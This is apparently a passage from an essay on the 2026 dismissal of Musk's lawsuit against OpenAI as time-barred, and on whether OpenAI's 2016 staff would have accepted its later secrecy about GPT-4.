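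On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

The jurors may well have been right about Musk, but a deadline for suing suits a single event, such as a theft, much better than a gradual change, which has no single date. Suppose a resident gave money to a library on condition that it stay open in the evenings, and she has three years to sue. If she sues when closing time moves from nine to a quarter to nine, the judge will say that the library is still open in the evening. If she waits four years, until it closes at five, the director can produce the notice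 from the first winter and argue that she should have foreseen the later cuts.

As defendants in Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI and Microsoft had to show that he knew enough to sue years earlier, while also maintaining that they had never done anything wrong. Local News Matters calls this argument delicate, though not quite contradictory.

For openness, the answer depends on which step counts as the breach. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and licensed the model to Microsoft in 2020, before every deadline in the case. It withheld GPT-4's methods in March 2023, after every deadline. A donor suing in 2024 would therefore have been too late if the breach was withholding weights, but in time if it was withholding methods.

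Still, limitation periods exist for good reasons. Witnesses forget, and other people commit money on the assumption that nobody will challenge an arrangement. Microsoft, for example, told the court that it had put more than $100 billion into OpenAI. Starting the period at the date of discovery already helps people who could not have known earlier, and Musk had better information than almost any other donor. The verdict is therefore decent evidence that a well-placed person could see by 2021 where OpenAI was heading, but it doesn't show that ordinary staff or outside researchers saw it too.

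The jurors also did not decide whether Musk's gifts carried an open-source condition, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether he had been misled. They never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Nor did they reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire away its employees for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The claim against Microsoft failed along with the others.

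Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" in a post quoted by The Decoder (2026), and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, an appeal would probably turn on a narrow point, such as when a reasonable person should have understood that OpenAI had changed. So even if Musk won the appeal, the court would not have ruled on what OpenAI had promised to publish.

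### How the staff of 2016 might have voted

If nobody asked the staff about the whole change, it matters how OpenAI's few dozen employees would have voted in the spring of 2016 had Brockman described the policy of March 2023 to them.

They would probably have refused. They had given up a lot of money to be there. In a February 2016 email about pay, Brockman told Musk that the founding team had first been offered salaries of $175,000, while Facebook's lab had verbally offered one of them, Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. People who accept such a pay cut usually care about what makes the job different, and OpenAI had advertised itself as an open lab without shareholders. Publishing also helped their careers.

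In the same email, Brockman wrote that Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash and that he didn't think "anyone good is saying yes". Apple still banned its AI researchers from publishing at the time, though Brockman did not give this as the reason. A founder who announced that spring that OpenAI would be as secretive as it later was about GPT-4 would have risked losing many of its researchers to Google.

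The same pay cuts can be used to argue that they would have agreed. On launch day Altman told Musk that the staff were joking that DeepMind's counteroffers didn't have "do the right thing" on their side. The staff were loyal to a mission, and a founder could have presented secrecy as part of it. Sutskever, whom the researchers respected, already believed that OpenAI should eventually stop sharing its science. In April 2018 Zilis reported that rapid progress in the lab's game-playing program had people inside worrying that AGI would come sooner than they had thought, and that worry makes secrecy easier to accept.

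Some early OpenAI staff later made a similar choice all at once. Dario Amodei, who had joined in 2016, co-founded Anthropic, which withheld most of its capability research from the start. But he and his colleagues gave safety as their reason, and they chose the policy as founders rather than employees.

People's reaction would have depended largely on the wording. Brockman could have said that in seven years OpenAI's models might help criminals, that training them would cost more than any donor would pay, and that the lab would then have to keep its methods private. Or he could have said that OpenAI would charge for its best model and hide its size so that other companies couldn't catch up. Both describe 2023 fairly accurately, but the same people could plausibly have accepted one and rejected the other.

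A refusal in 2016 would also be hard to interpret, because the staff would have voted before they had seen GPT-3 or known what it cost to train. If they would have refused in 2016 but agreed in 2023 because of what they had learned since, the small steps did them no harm. The vote is relevant to the question of gradual change only if people with the loyalties of 2016 and the knowledge of 2023 would still have refused. The outside critics of March 2023 knew the public part of this and mostly objected, but they were disadvantaged by the secrecy and owned no shares.

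Musk is the only person who gave a written answer at both the start and the end of the change, with his "Yup" in 2016 and his complaint in 2020. He may have agreed to a much smaller change than the one that followed, or he may have changed his mind once he was no longer in charge. By the time he testified, he owned a competitor. Others who worked at OpenAI in 2016 could still say how they would have voted, but they would be answering after ten years of success, quarrels and lawsuits, and some of them hold very valuable shares.
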